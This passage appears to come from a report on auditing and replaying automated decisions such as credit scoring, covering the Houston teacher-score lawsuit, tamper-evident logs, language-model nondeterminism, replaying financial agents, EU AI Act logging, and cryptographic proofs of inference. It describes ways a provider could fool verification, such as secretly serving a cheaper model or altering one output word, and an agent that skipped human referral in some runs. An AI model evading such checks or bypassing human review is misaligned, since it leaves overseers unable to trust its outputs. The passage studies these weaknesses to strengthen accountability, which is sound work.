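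The district replied that the constitution doesn't entitle anyone to reproduce a score "down to the last decimal point". But in Houston, a teacher at −2.01 and one at −1.99 fell into different bands, though the expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

In May 2017 the court held that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct, and it let their claim of unfair procedure go forward. SAS could keep its secrets, but if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy of using the scores.

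All the other claims failed. The teachers had argued that the scores had no rational connection with effective teaching, but the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The court also rejected the teachers' arguments that the system was too vague and denied them equal protection.

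The claim about procedure never reached trial. Loewus (2017) reported that October, in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, that the district had agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for dismissal. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the national teachers' union (AFT), specifies that the ban applies as long as a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score.

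### What the lender has to keep

Suppose a regulator wants to replay the refused loan application a year later. The lender must have kept:

- **The inputs as they stood.** The applicant's file has changed since then. She has now spent 26 months at her address, and she may have paid off some of her debts.
- **The software and the model.** A version number is useless if the lender has overwritten that version. It needs the weights themselves, and the code that turned a credit file into four numbers.
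- **The settings.** These include the cutoff of 60, which is probably in a configuration file somewhere and not in the model.
- **The random seed, if the program uses chance.** A seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices, so the same seed should produce the same choices.
- **Whatever the system fetched from outside.** If it asked a credit agency for a report, the lender needs the report it received that day, because the agency may send a different one now.
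- **What people did.** An officer may have corrected an entry or overridden the score.

Houston adds another item to the record for systems that score people against each other. If the lender scored each applicant against everyone else who applied that week, it would have to keep the whole week's files to replay one refusal.

### Catching cheats at Counter-Strike

A lender that keeps all these records could still edit them before the regulator arrives. Computer scientists had a method for dealing with this well before current worries about opaque models. In *Accountable Virtual Machines*, Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010) imagine that Alice relies on software running on Bob's computer, which she can't inspect. She wants to know, without having to trust Bob, whether the computer ran the software they agreed on.

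Alice keeps a reference copy of the software, and Bob runs his own copy inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer within his real one. A monitoring program logs every message that goes in or out, and anything that could make a second run turn out differently, such as each reading of the clock and the exact time of each keystroke.

The log is tamper-evident, meaning that Bob can alter it but Alice will notice. Each entry has a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents together with the previous entry's hash:

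hash of entry 3 = *H*(hash of entry 2, contents of entry 3)

*H* is a function that in practice never gives two different inputs the same hash. If Bob changes entry 2, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all later entries. Whenever Bob's machine sends Alice a message, it attaches a signed copy of the latest hash, which she saves. An edited log won't match the hashes she already has.

To audit Bob, Alice checks his log against her saved hashes. Then she feeds the recorded inputs into her reference copy of the software at the recorded moments and compares its outputs with those in the log. If Bob ran different software, the outputs will eventually differ. She can give the log and the signed hashes to a third party, who can repeat the check without trusting Alice or Bob.

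Haeberlen and colleagues tried this on Counter-Strike, a shooting game for which many cheats are available. One cheat gives a player unlimited ammunition by constantly resetting the ammunition count in the computer's memory. In the reference copy, a player who has fired the last round can't fire again, so the replay diverges from the log at the next shot. The researchers examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that an audit would expose every one. They ran four in real games, and each time the cheater failed the audit and the honest players passed.

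The game's frame rate fell by 13%, from 158 frames a second to 137, and message round trips took about 5 milliseconds longer. The log grew by 148 megabytes an hour after compression. The replay took about as long as the game, roughly 33 minutes in the timed session. The overhead would probably be much lower for a lender, since the largest part of the log recorded the exact timing of events such as keystrokes, which a loan application doesn't require.

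The audit can only detect departures from the reference copy, a limitation that matters more for loans than for games. If the reference copy has a bug, the replay reproduces it and the audit succeeds. To find the bug, someone has to compare the software with a specification of what it was supposed to do, which Kroll describes as recognised good practice in software development.

The other limitation is that a replay can't check whether an input is genuine if it didn't arrive as a message from someone else. A cheat could build a device that aims the gun and plug it in as if it were a mouse. The log would record its movements as ordinary mouse movements, and the replay would match. Similarly, once the stranger's late payment is in the applicant's file, a replay uses it as if it were correct.

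Alice also has a reference copy, which a regulator usually lacks. The next section discusses how a regulator can manage without one when the lender insists on secrecy.

### One prompt and 80 answers

The audit depends on the same software producing the same output from the same inputs. This is true for practical purposes of the lender's four-input model, but often not of a large language model that processes applicants' statements.

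A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, commercial services don't reliably give identical answers to identical questions.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A real model keeps more digits but performs billions of such additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in a total can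 change which one ranks first, and that token may affect everything the model writes afterwards.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, showed that the answer one user gets depends on how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers, so the variation is mostly not caused by the order in which a chip's parallel processors happen to finish, as many engineers had believed.

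The lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

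In a speed test with a smaller model, a set of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten calculations, which the lab had made little effort to speed up. Others quickly adopted the idea, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on the lab's work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

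A lender that runs its own language model can make the model's answers repeatable if it accepts slower ones. It also has to record which chips and software libraries it used, because the answers may differ on others. A lender that rents its model from another company depends on that company to offer a repeatable mode and keep the old version available.

If an exact repeat is impossible, the regulator can run the application many times and count the refusals. If the model refuses it 99 times out of 100, that is good evidence that the original refusal was not caused by server load. If it refuses 60 times and approves 40, the refusal depended largely on who else was using the server at that moment. The applicant would then have a strong complaint that she could not have discovered from a list of reasons for refusal.

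### Agents that gather their own evidence

Lenders and banks have begun to use agents, which are language models that decide which databases to query and what to do next. An agent's inputs therefore depend on its own earlier choices. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes two ways of running an agent again. In a live rerun, the agent queries the real databases, which may have changed since the first run. In a controlled replay, it gets the responses recorded during the first run. If it makes a query it didn't make the first time, there is no recorded response, so the person running the replay needs a rule for that case.

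Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of agents on two invented office tasks, sorting compliance alerts and dealing with faulty data. In the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

A difference in tool calls between runs may be harmless, since two lookups can often happen in either order. It may have mattered in one case, where the agent had to deal with a trade recorded at a negative price. The agent quarantined the record in all three runs, but in only one did it also call a tool that refers the case to a human. A regulator who compared only the decisions would have seen three identical results. The reverse also happened when another model used the same tools in the same order but reached a different decision.

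Three matching replays are weak evidence that an agent is consistent. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent which gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all of three runs, but only a 43% chance in all of eight.

The study's own logs had several defects. For the Anthropic models, they listed a temperature of zero, but the program had never sent that setting, so the models used their default. When the program couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in "quarantine" or "investigate", depending on the task, and nobody can tell those entries from real decisions. It also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision varied, and left the tools' responses blank. Khatchadourian discloses all this and limits the conclusions accordingly. A lender's log could easily have the same defects without anyone noticing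 until a court asked for it.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records the input and output of every step an agent takes, whether the agent is calling the model, using a tool or choosing what to do next. In a full replay, each step returns its recorded output, so the model isn't called again. A developer can also run selected steps live, with new code, and take the rest from the record.

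In one of six test incidents, a customer asks for a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent's tool treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. When the developer adds a limit to the trading tool and reruns it on the model's recorded request, the limit blocks the sale. Full replays of all six incidents were identical 20 times out of 20, but the incidents used simulated models, so this shows only that the recording works. If a step reads a clock or a database that the developer forgot to mark, the replay may differ from the original without warning.

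This kind of replay would be useful in a dispute over how the lender's software handled a model's recommendation. Suppose the language model recommended approval but the applicant was refused. Replaying the recorded recommendation through the rest of the software would show where it became a refusal, but not why the model made that recommendation or whether it would do so again.

### Would the AI Act's logs be enough?

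*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping deployers monitor its operation. For credit models, the duty starts in December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

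The article doesn't mention running a decision again. For most systems, including credit models, it doesn't require the log to contain a person's inputs or the model version. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as police face recognition. Those logs must include when the system was in use, which database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

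Even that list covers only the inputs that produced a match. A police force could delete the data of everyone who didn't trigger an alert, as South Wales Police did, and still meet the minimum in Article 12.

Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. CEN, the European standards body, published its draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment in May 2026. Under the draft's interpretation of the traceability that Article 12 requires, the logs must allow an authority or provider to reconstruct "a sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if they can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could meet that standard by recording which version ran and when, without keeping what it would need to reproduce the score of 54.

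The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its substance. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, reports that an earlier draft of that standard calls for error messages, retries, timestamps and interventions by human operators, but prescribes no fixed format. Engineers need most of these to find out why a system broke down. A refusal at 54 isn't a breakdown, so such a log might contain little about it. Neither standard was final in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), so both could still change.

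Article 19, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

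The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a legal dispute. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's ruling, so a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them years before a judge knew what to ask for. CEN's draft partly addresses this problem. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, it requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its origin, though a refused loan may not count as irreversible.

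So a lender could comply with both articles and still be unable to replay the decision. It could also design its logs to allow a replay, which would cost almost nothing for a model with four inputs. The Act leaves that choice to the lender, and a lender that expects to lose an argument about its model has a reason not to keep such logs.

### What a replay leaves out

Even with a perfect log, only the computer's part of a decision can be run again. If a loan officer looked at the score of 54 and chose not to make an exception, nobody can rerun her judgement. The lender can only record what she saw, what she decided and the reasons she gave at the time.

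Cobbe and colleagues propose a broader approach called reviewability, which they take from English administrative law. When English judges review an official decision, they look at the whole process that led to it, including what happened before anyone considered the individual case. Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record what both people and software did at each stage, from commissioning a system and choosing its training data to making decisions and investigating their effects.

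In Houston, each teacher got a SAS score and a rating from supervisors for classroom teaching. The teachers alleged that the district pressed supervisors to align those ratings with the scores. The district denied it, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found a genuine dispute about the facts. If the teachers were right, a low score counted twice. Rerunning every SAS calculation would not have revealed this, but the district's emails or minutes might have.

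Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead reviewers about where a problem lies. If the lender logs everything about its model and nothing about its officers, a reviewer will probably blame the model. But they don't recommend recording everything, because indiscriminate records expose people's private data and can let an organisation hide an awkward fact among many dull ones. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own logs, which contain enough to reproduce everything that happened in the virtual machine, more than an auditor needs.

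### Three runs of the refused loan

Suppose the lender kept everything on the list, and has since replaced its model with a newer version. The applicant has shown that one of the two late payments belongs to her namesake. The regulator runs the application three times:

| Model | Applicant's file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version in the log | As logged | 54 | Refused |
| The current version | As logged | 61 | Approved |
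| The version in the log | Without the stranger's entry | 63 | Approved |

The score of 54 shows that the logged file and model produce the result the lender reported. Nobody typed in a lower number, and the refusal followed from the cutoff of 60. This is accuracy in the Houston court's sense, except that the court also required the right data. Rerunning the decision can't reveal that the data were wrong, because it reproduces the error. The check also depends on the lender having handed over the genuine file and model.

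The score of 61 shows that the lender has changed its model in a way that matters to this applicant. The old model wasn't necessarily wrong, since the lender may have had new data or decided to take more risk. But the regulator still needs the old version. If the lender had kept only the current one, the regulator would have got an approval from the file that led to a refusal, and she might have accused the lender of ignoring its own model. A lender could also hide a fault in its old model by correcting it and then inviting the regulator to test the corrected version.

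The score of 63 shows that the lender refused the applicant because of the stranger's entry. With a correct file, the same model and the same cutoff, the lender would have approved the loan. The regulator can conclude this because her first run reproduced the original score of 54. If it had returned 57, she would have known that something in her set-up differed from the original, and she couldn't have been sure that the correction alone had raised the score.

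The lender had told the applicant that one fewer late payment would have brought her score to 61, but the regulator's rerun gave 63. Both figures can be right. The lender changed only the number of late payments, from 2 to 1, while the regulator deleted the stranger's entry from the credit file and had the lender's software recalculate every input. The entry was for an unpaid bill of 600 euros, which the software had also counted among the applicant's debts. Deleting it lowered her debts from 9,000 euros to 8,400, which added another two points. The regulator could find this second error only because the lender had kept the original credit file and the code that processed it, as well as the four numbers that went into the model.

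If a language model had produced the scores, one run of each kind wouldn't be enough. The regulator would have to repeat each run until she knew how much the scores vary when nothing is changed. A rise from 54 to 63 means a lot if repeated runs stay within a point of each other, but very little if they range from 50 to 65.

None of the three runs shows that the lender's rule was fair or lawful. If the model took points off for a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic group, it would take them off again in every replay, and the scores would match. The Houston settlement has the same limitation. The district could go back to dismissing teachers over their students' test results if it found a vendor whose scores the teachers could check, even if those scores were no better at identifying good teachers.

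## How can a replay be trusted if the algorithm stays secret?

When the regulator replayed the refused loan, she had to assume that the lender had given her the model it used. A lender with a mistake to hide could build a cleaner model after the complaint, adjust it until it scored the applicant's file at 54, and hand it over with a matching log. Unlike Alice in the Counter-Strike audits, the regulator had no reference copy to compare with the model she received, because a lender that treats its model as a trade secret won't give out copies in advance.

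Publishing everything would solve that problem, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes the drawbacks. Competitors would get the lender's formula, and the logs would expose every applicant's finances. Some rules also stop working once people know them. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid those signs. That argument is weaker for an input like late payments, because applicants who learned that these lower their score might start paying on time, which would do the lender little harm.

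Even someone who has read a published rule may wonder whether an official applied it to her or singled her out on a whim. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose a way for an organisation to prove, without revealing its rule, that it followed the rule.

### The same rule for everybody

They want to prove procedural regularity, which means that an organisation decided every case by the same rule, fixed in advance and correctly executed. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs should be able to reproduce each result. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the outcome may control the random numbers. The idea comes from American constitutional law, under which a rule should apply generally and not target one person.

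The lender would breach procedural regularity if it raised the cutoff to 65 for a man its manager disliked. But even an arbitrary rule, such as refusing everyone born on a Tuesday, would comply if the lender had fixed it beforehand and made no exceptions.

### Sealing a number

A cryptographic commitment is a code, published in advance, that lets anyone detect a later change to a secret file. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope.

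Suppose the lender wants to commit to its cutoff of 60 without revealing it. It picks a random key, 4821, and writes the cutoff after it to get 482160. It squares this number, which gives 232,478,265,600, and publishes the middle four digits, 7826. A year later it reveals the cutoff and the key, and the regulator repeats the calculation and gets 7826. If the lender falsely claimed a cutoff of 55, the regulator would square 482155, get 232,473,444,025, and find 7344 in the middle instead of 7826.

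The key keeps the cutoff secret. If the code were made without the key, a competitor could calculate the code for each of the 101 possible cutoffs from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

This toy version is too weak to use because it has only 10,000 possible codes. The lender could try other keys until one gave 7826 with a cutoff of 55. Real commitments use hash functions, like the one that protected the Counter-Strike logs, with so many possible codes that this search is hopeless. A hash function also accepts a file of any size, so the lender can commit to its whole model, including the weights, with a code short enough to print in a newspaper.

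A commitment doesn't stop the lender from sealing a meaningless file or pretending to lose the key. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the hidden information was unfavorable to the lender, as American courts may do when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence. They would prefer to prevent the problem, which requires a second tool.

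### Proving a result without showing the rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard classroom example, Anna has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they are different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. After 20 correct answers her friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

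Proofs about computer programs also depend on unpredictable questions. In a common design, the lender's computer records each step of the calculation, encodes the steps as a curve and commits to it. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and more complicated curves can cross only a limited number of times, so checking the lender's curve at a point chosen randomly from an enormous number will almost certainly reveal a false step. Random masking keeps the checked values from revealing anything about the model. A hash of the commitment can supply the random point, so the lender can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

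Applied to the loan, the protocol of Kroll and colleagues has three steps:

1. Before it decides any applications, the lender publishes commitment A, which seals its code, weights and cutoff.
2. For each application, it makes commitment B to the inputs and commitment C to the result.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the result in C.

The applicant could receive the keys to B and C and check that they contain her file and the refusal she received. Every applicant's proof refers to the same published A, so the lender can't secretly use one rule for her and another for everyone else. If she sues, the court can order the lender to open A, and the judge will know that the model inside is the one that refused her.

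The lender could also prove how its model would score an altered file. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a proof that a credit score would stay the same if the applicant's sex were reversed. The lender could use the same method to prove its claim that the applicant would have scored 61 with one late payment instead of two.

All this has to be in place before the decision. If the lender publishes its first commitment after the applicant complains, that commitment proves nothing about the model used to refuse her.

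### The visa lottery

Randomness makes cheating easier to hide. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the American diversity visa lottery, which, as they describe it, awarded 50,000 permanent visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The State Department sorted applicants into six regions, put each region's applicants in random order, and took a certain number from the top of each list.

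Many applicants suspected that the draw favoured people the American government liked. Winners could face reprisals at home from people who assumed they had secretly helped American agencies. The first results announced for the 2012 lottery were also wrong, because of programming errors and lax management.

Publishing the code wouldn't have settled the suspicions. The program used new random numbers each time it ran, so a second run would have produced different winners. A computer can produce thousands of lists in minutes, so an official who disliked the first list could have rerun the program until a friend won, then published that list. It would still be a possible result of the published code, as would almost any other list.

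The solution is to generate the random numbers in a way that nobody can control. Before the draw, the department publishes commitments to its code, to all the applications, and to a secret number, say 314. Then somebody draws another number at a public ceremony, say 872. The department reveals its 314, adds the two numbers and keeps the last three digits, which gives a seed of 186. (A real seed would be much longer.) Neither side could choose the seed, because the department committed to its number before the public one was drawn, and the people at the ceremony didn't know the department's. The seed determines every random choice in the program, so only one list of winners is possible.

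The department could still try to help a friend by rearranging the applications before the draw. To prevent this, the program can calculate each applicant's place from the seed and the contents of the application, so their order doesn't matter. The department then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed code, applications and seed produce the winners it announced, without naming the people who lost. If the department disliked the result, it could refuse to reveal 314, but everyone would notice.

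A lender that uses a language model could cheat in the same way. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the lender can run an application ten times and log the answer it prefers. The lender could remove this doubt by letting the applicant supply part of the random seed.

### How far the proofs reach now

The time needed to prove a run is no longer a serious obstacle for a model like the lender's. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports times for a version of VGG-16, an image classifier, with 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An early system took 88.3 seconds to prove one run, and a recent one takes 2.2 seconds. Many credit models are far smaller.

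Proofs are much harder to produce for language models. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token on a model with 7 billion parameters, and judged them impractical for commercial use. A year later, two new systems were thousands of times faster on larger models.

One is FlashProve, which a company uses to commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from that model (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The other is Sable, which Solberg tested on models with about 30 billion parameters (*Sable*, 2026). Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

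| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one graphics chip | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
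| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No |

The third row is only a rough guide, because each team compared its costs with a different way of running the model. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) described an earlier system of this kind as early-stage infrastructure, unsuited to replacing ordinary high-volume services. A chatbot company with millions of users would struggle with costs like these, but a lender could afford a few cents for a decision about thousands of euros.

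The last row matters more to a lender with a secret model. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token, the most likely next one. That would be enough if the lender's model answered "approve" or "refuse" in a single token, but not if it wrote a page of reasons.

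Both systems also produce proofs about a modified version of the model. The developers first convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic to avoid the rounding differences that make a language model's answers vary, but this changes its behaviour. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A lender therefore has to use the converted model for both its decisions and its proofs, because proofs from the converted model prove nothing about decisions made with the original.

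Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, sees this as a basic flaw and proposes leaving the original model unchanged. (Song is an independent researcher, and the system is not a product of the FlashProve team.) The company would commit to a record of the calculation and prove that a random sample of its steps is correct, allowing for rounding. This could catch a company that saves money by secretly using a cheaper model. But at the default settings, the company could get just under half the calculation wrong and still pass. Song also says the method does not cover small changes to the output after the full calculation. A lender could turn an approval into a refusal by changing one word, so the method is unsuitable for disputes about single decisions.

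### Judges, experts and escrow

A court or regulator can also examine the secret material in private. The CJEU chose this route for alleged trade secrets in CK's case. Private review needs no new technology, but the applicant can't challenge evidence she hasn't seen, and a judge can't learn much from a file of weights.

The court can appoint an expert who promises confidentiality. The expert can replay the decision, change the inputs, read the design documents and ask the lender's staff why the cutoff is 60, which a zero-knowledge proof can't explain. But the expert depends on what the lender hands over and may not get enough access, as happened to the teachers' expert in Houston. Both sides also have to accept one person's word about something they can't check.

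Escrow deals with the risk that the lender alters or loses an old model. Businesses already use it for software they depend on. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt. A lender could deposit each version of its model before using it. After a complaint, the escrow company could release the relevant version to a court's expert without needing to understand the model itself.

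However, the lender might deposit one model and use another. Kroll and colleagues report a similar problem with American voting machines. Officials certify the software before an election, but polling stations in many places have used updated versions that nobody had certified.

A published commitment would improve all three arrangements at almost no cost. If the lender publishes one on the day it starts using a model, a judge, expert or escrow company can later confirm that the lender has handed over the same model. The expert can then replay the disputed decision and a random sample of others. If the lender secretly used a different rule for 1% of applicants, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would probably miss a different rule used for only one person, but that person can complain and have her own case replayed.

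Most lenders could stop there. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra trouble when an organisation has to convince people who wouldn't believe any expert it chose. In the visa lottery, for example, a losing applicant in another country has little reason to trust a person appointed by an American court.

### A perfect proof of a bad decision

Neither a replay nor a proof can show that the rule was fair. Kroll and colleagues point out that a rule can look general but target one person. If a tax authority gives extra weight to a particular combination of postcode, sex and month of birth, only one taxpayer may fit. Fixing the rule before anyone applies makes such targeting harder, but somebody still has to read the rule to notice it.

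The lender could prove more than regularity, but the proof might not mean much. Any model that doesn't receive the applicant's sex will pass a test that reverses it, and Gillis's simulations showed that deleting such a variable may achieve little. The lender could instead prove, without disclosing anybody's file, that its approval rates for two groups differ by less than some limit. Someone would first have to choose the measure of fairness, and ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about that choice. Kroll and colleagues don't think fixed criteria can settle such questions, and want courts and regulators to keep reviewing fairness after decisions are made.

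A proof can't catch a false input either, such as the stranger's late payment. The State Department could add invented applicants to the visa lottery and give any place they won to whomever it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving a list contains no extra names is hard, though research on electronic voting offers some methods. Song likewise doesn't cover whether the information a model gets from outside tools is true. A credit agency could sign its reports to stop a lender from altering them, but the agency may have confused two people with the same name before it signed.

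Finally, very few people can judge whether a proof system works. The applicant can run a program that checks the proof in 20 seconds, but she has to trust whoever wrote the program. FlashProve's developers wrote a second checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and it agreed with the main one on every test. But according to Pogorelec, the developers don't promise that their paper, the protocol they verified in Lean and the software people run all match.

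Official endorsement may not reassure people either. The American standards institute NIST publishes random numbers that a lottery could use. Kroll and colleagues note that some people distrust these numbers because NIST once approved a random-number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a back door.

The applicant has to trust experts too, so these doubts don't make proofs worse than experts. A consumer organisation that distrusts the official checker can commission another one without asking the lender, whereas only the court's expert can see the secret model. But a valid proof shows only that the lender applied its sealed rule to the applicant's file. She still doesn't know what the rule is or why 54 was too low, so the lender owes her an explanation as well.

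## What do outside tests miss?

A regulator can learn a lot by sending files to the lender's model and looking at the scores. But each test covers only one file, and there are far more possible files than anyone can test.

Thirty yes-or-no inputs can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests a second could try them all in 12 days, but every extra input doubles the number of combinations. With 60 inputs, trying them all would take more than 36,000 years, even at a million tests a second.

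The lender's model has only four inputs, but each can take many values. If income can be any whole number of euros up to 10,000, debts up to 50,000, late payments up to 10 and months at an address up to 600, there are more than 3 trillion possible files. Suppose the regulator picks 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing wrong. If the model mishandled more than one file in 1,000, she would very probably have noticed, but it could still mishandle about 3 billion files.

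Most of those files describe nobody, so the problem is smaller than the number suggests. The bigger problem is that random files don't resemble real applicants. Many people have no debts, but a sample of 3,000 random files has only about a 6% chance of including one with no debts. The regulator could therefore miss a fault that affects thousands of the lender's customers. If she tests real applications instead, she will miss faults that affect only rare cases.

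Kroll and colleagues warn that a test reveals little about untested inputs, even ones that differ only slightly. Testers usually assume that similar files get similar scores, but reading the code as well can show whether they do. If the code treats all debts between 5,000 and 10,000 euros alike, one test covers the whole range.

### A checker that cannot exist

Computer scientists have proved that no program can correctly determine, for every lending program, whether it ever refuses people because of their religion. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do.

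No checker can correctly determine whether every possible lending program discriminates. Suppose a company sells one that is always right. A programmer could put a copy of it inside a lending program, run it on that same program, and make the program do the opposite of the result. The program would reject every applicant of one religion if the result was "never discriminates", and approve everyone if the result was "discriminates".

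Despite this, people may still be able to establish facts about a particular program. With the lender's model, the main obstacle is instead the number of files to try, which is 3 trillion. The model takes a limited range of inputs and always finishes, so in principle someone could try them all.

Engineers can also build software so that a chosen property is easy to check. Kroll and colleagues give the example of aviation, where engineers do this to ensure that guidance software never crashes. The lender could put its scoring in a separate module that receives only the four numbers. An inspector could then confirm from the module's connections that it never receives anyone's religion. The lender could also restrict its model so that an extra late payment can never raise a score, and prove this for all 3 trillion files at once.

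The lender has to plan for such guarantees while building the system, because adding them afterwards may be impossible. Somebody also has to state the property exactly, as in "an extra late payment never raises the score." "The model does not discriminate" is too vague, and lawmakers often leave such terms vague on purpose.

### Volkswagen on the road

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit called the International Council on Clean Transportation, drove three diesel cars with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. Two were Volkswagens, which had met the American limits in laboratory tests. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

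The results, published in 2014, showed that emissions were too high but not why. A faulty part could have been the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator tested them again after the update and still found too much pollution. In September 2015, when American authorities were threatening not to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and fully controlled emissions only during that test.

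Outside testing was therefore enough to force a confession. The code added evidence of design, because a worn-out part can raise emissions, but someone has to write instructions for recognising a test. In 2017, the computer scientist Moritz Contag and colleagues reported finding a potential function for recognising tests in more than 400 of about 900 versions of engine software, spanning eight years.

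### The undisclosed step in New York's DNA program

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for samples that contain several people's DNA. The program calculates how much more likely the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if a stranger had. The laboratory tested FST on mixtures of known people's DNA, a state commission approved it, and prosecutors used its results in more than 1,300 cases. For years, courts refused to let defence experts see the code.

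In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to give the code to Kevin Johnson's defence. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation under certain conditions. The laboratory had not disclosed this step to the commission, but maintained that the change was minor and the results were reliable.

A defendant probably could not have found the step by looking at results. FST produces a single number, and nobody outside the laboratory knows what that number should be. If it calculates that the evidence is 1,000 times more likely when the correct figure is 700, the result doesn't look wrong.

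Once the code was public, Jeanna Matthews and colleagues could measure the function's effect by running the laboratory's own 439 validation samples with and without it. They found that it dropped data in 104 of the samples and tended to make people who had not contributed to a sample look more like contributors. These were ordinary tests of inputs and outputs, but the researchers could design them only because Adams had read the code and found the function.

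People can also miss flaws when they read the code. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in software that much of the internet relied on. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and the best commercial tools for finding this type of error missed it.

### Who gets Spain's electricity discount?

Since 2017 a Spanish government program called BOSCO has determined which households are poor or vulnerable enough to get a discount on their electricity. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes, a no without any reasons, or a message that it could not check.

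Civio, a non-profit that monitors public bodies, reported that BOSCO was wrongly refusing widows. It also found that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. Civio found both errors without the code, but it couldn't tell whether there were more.

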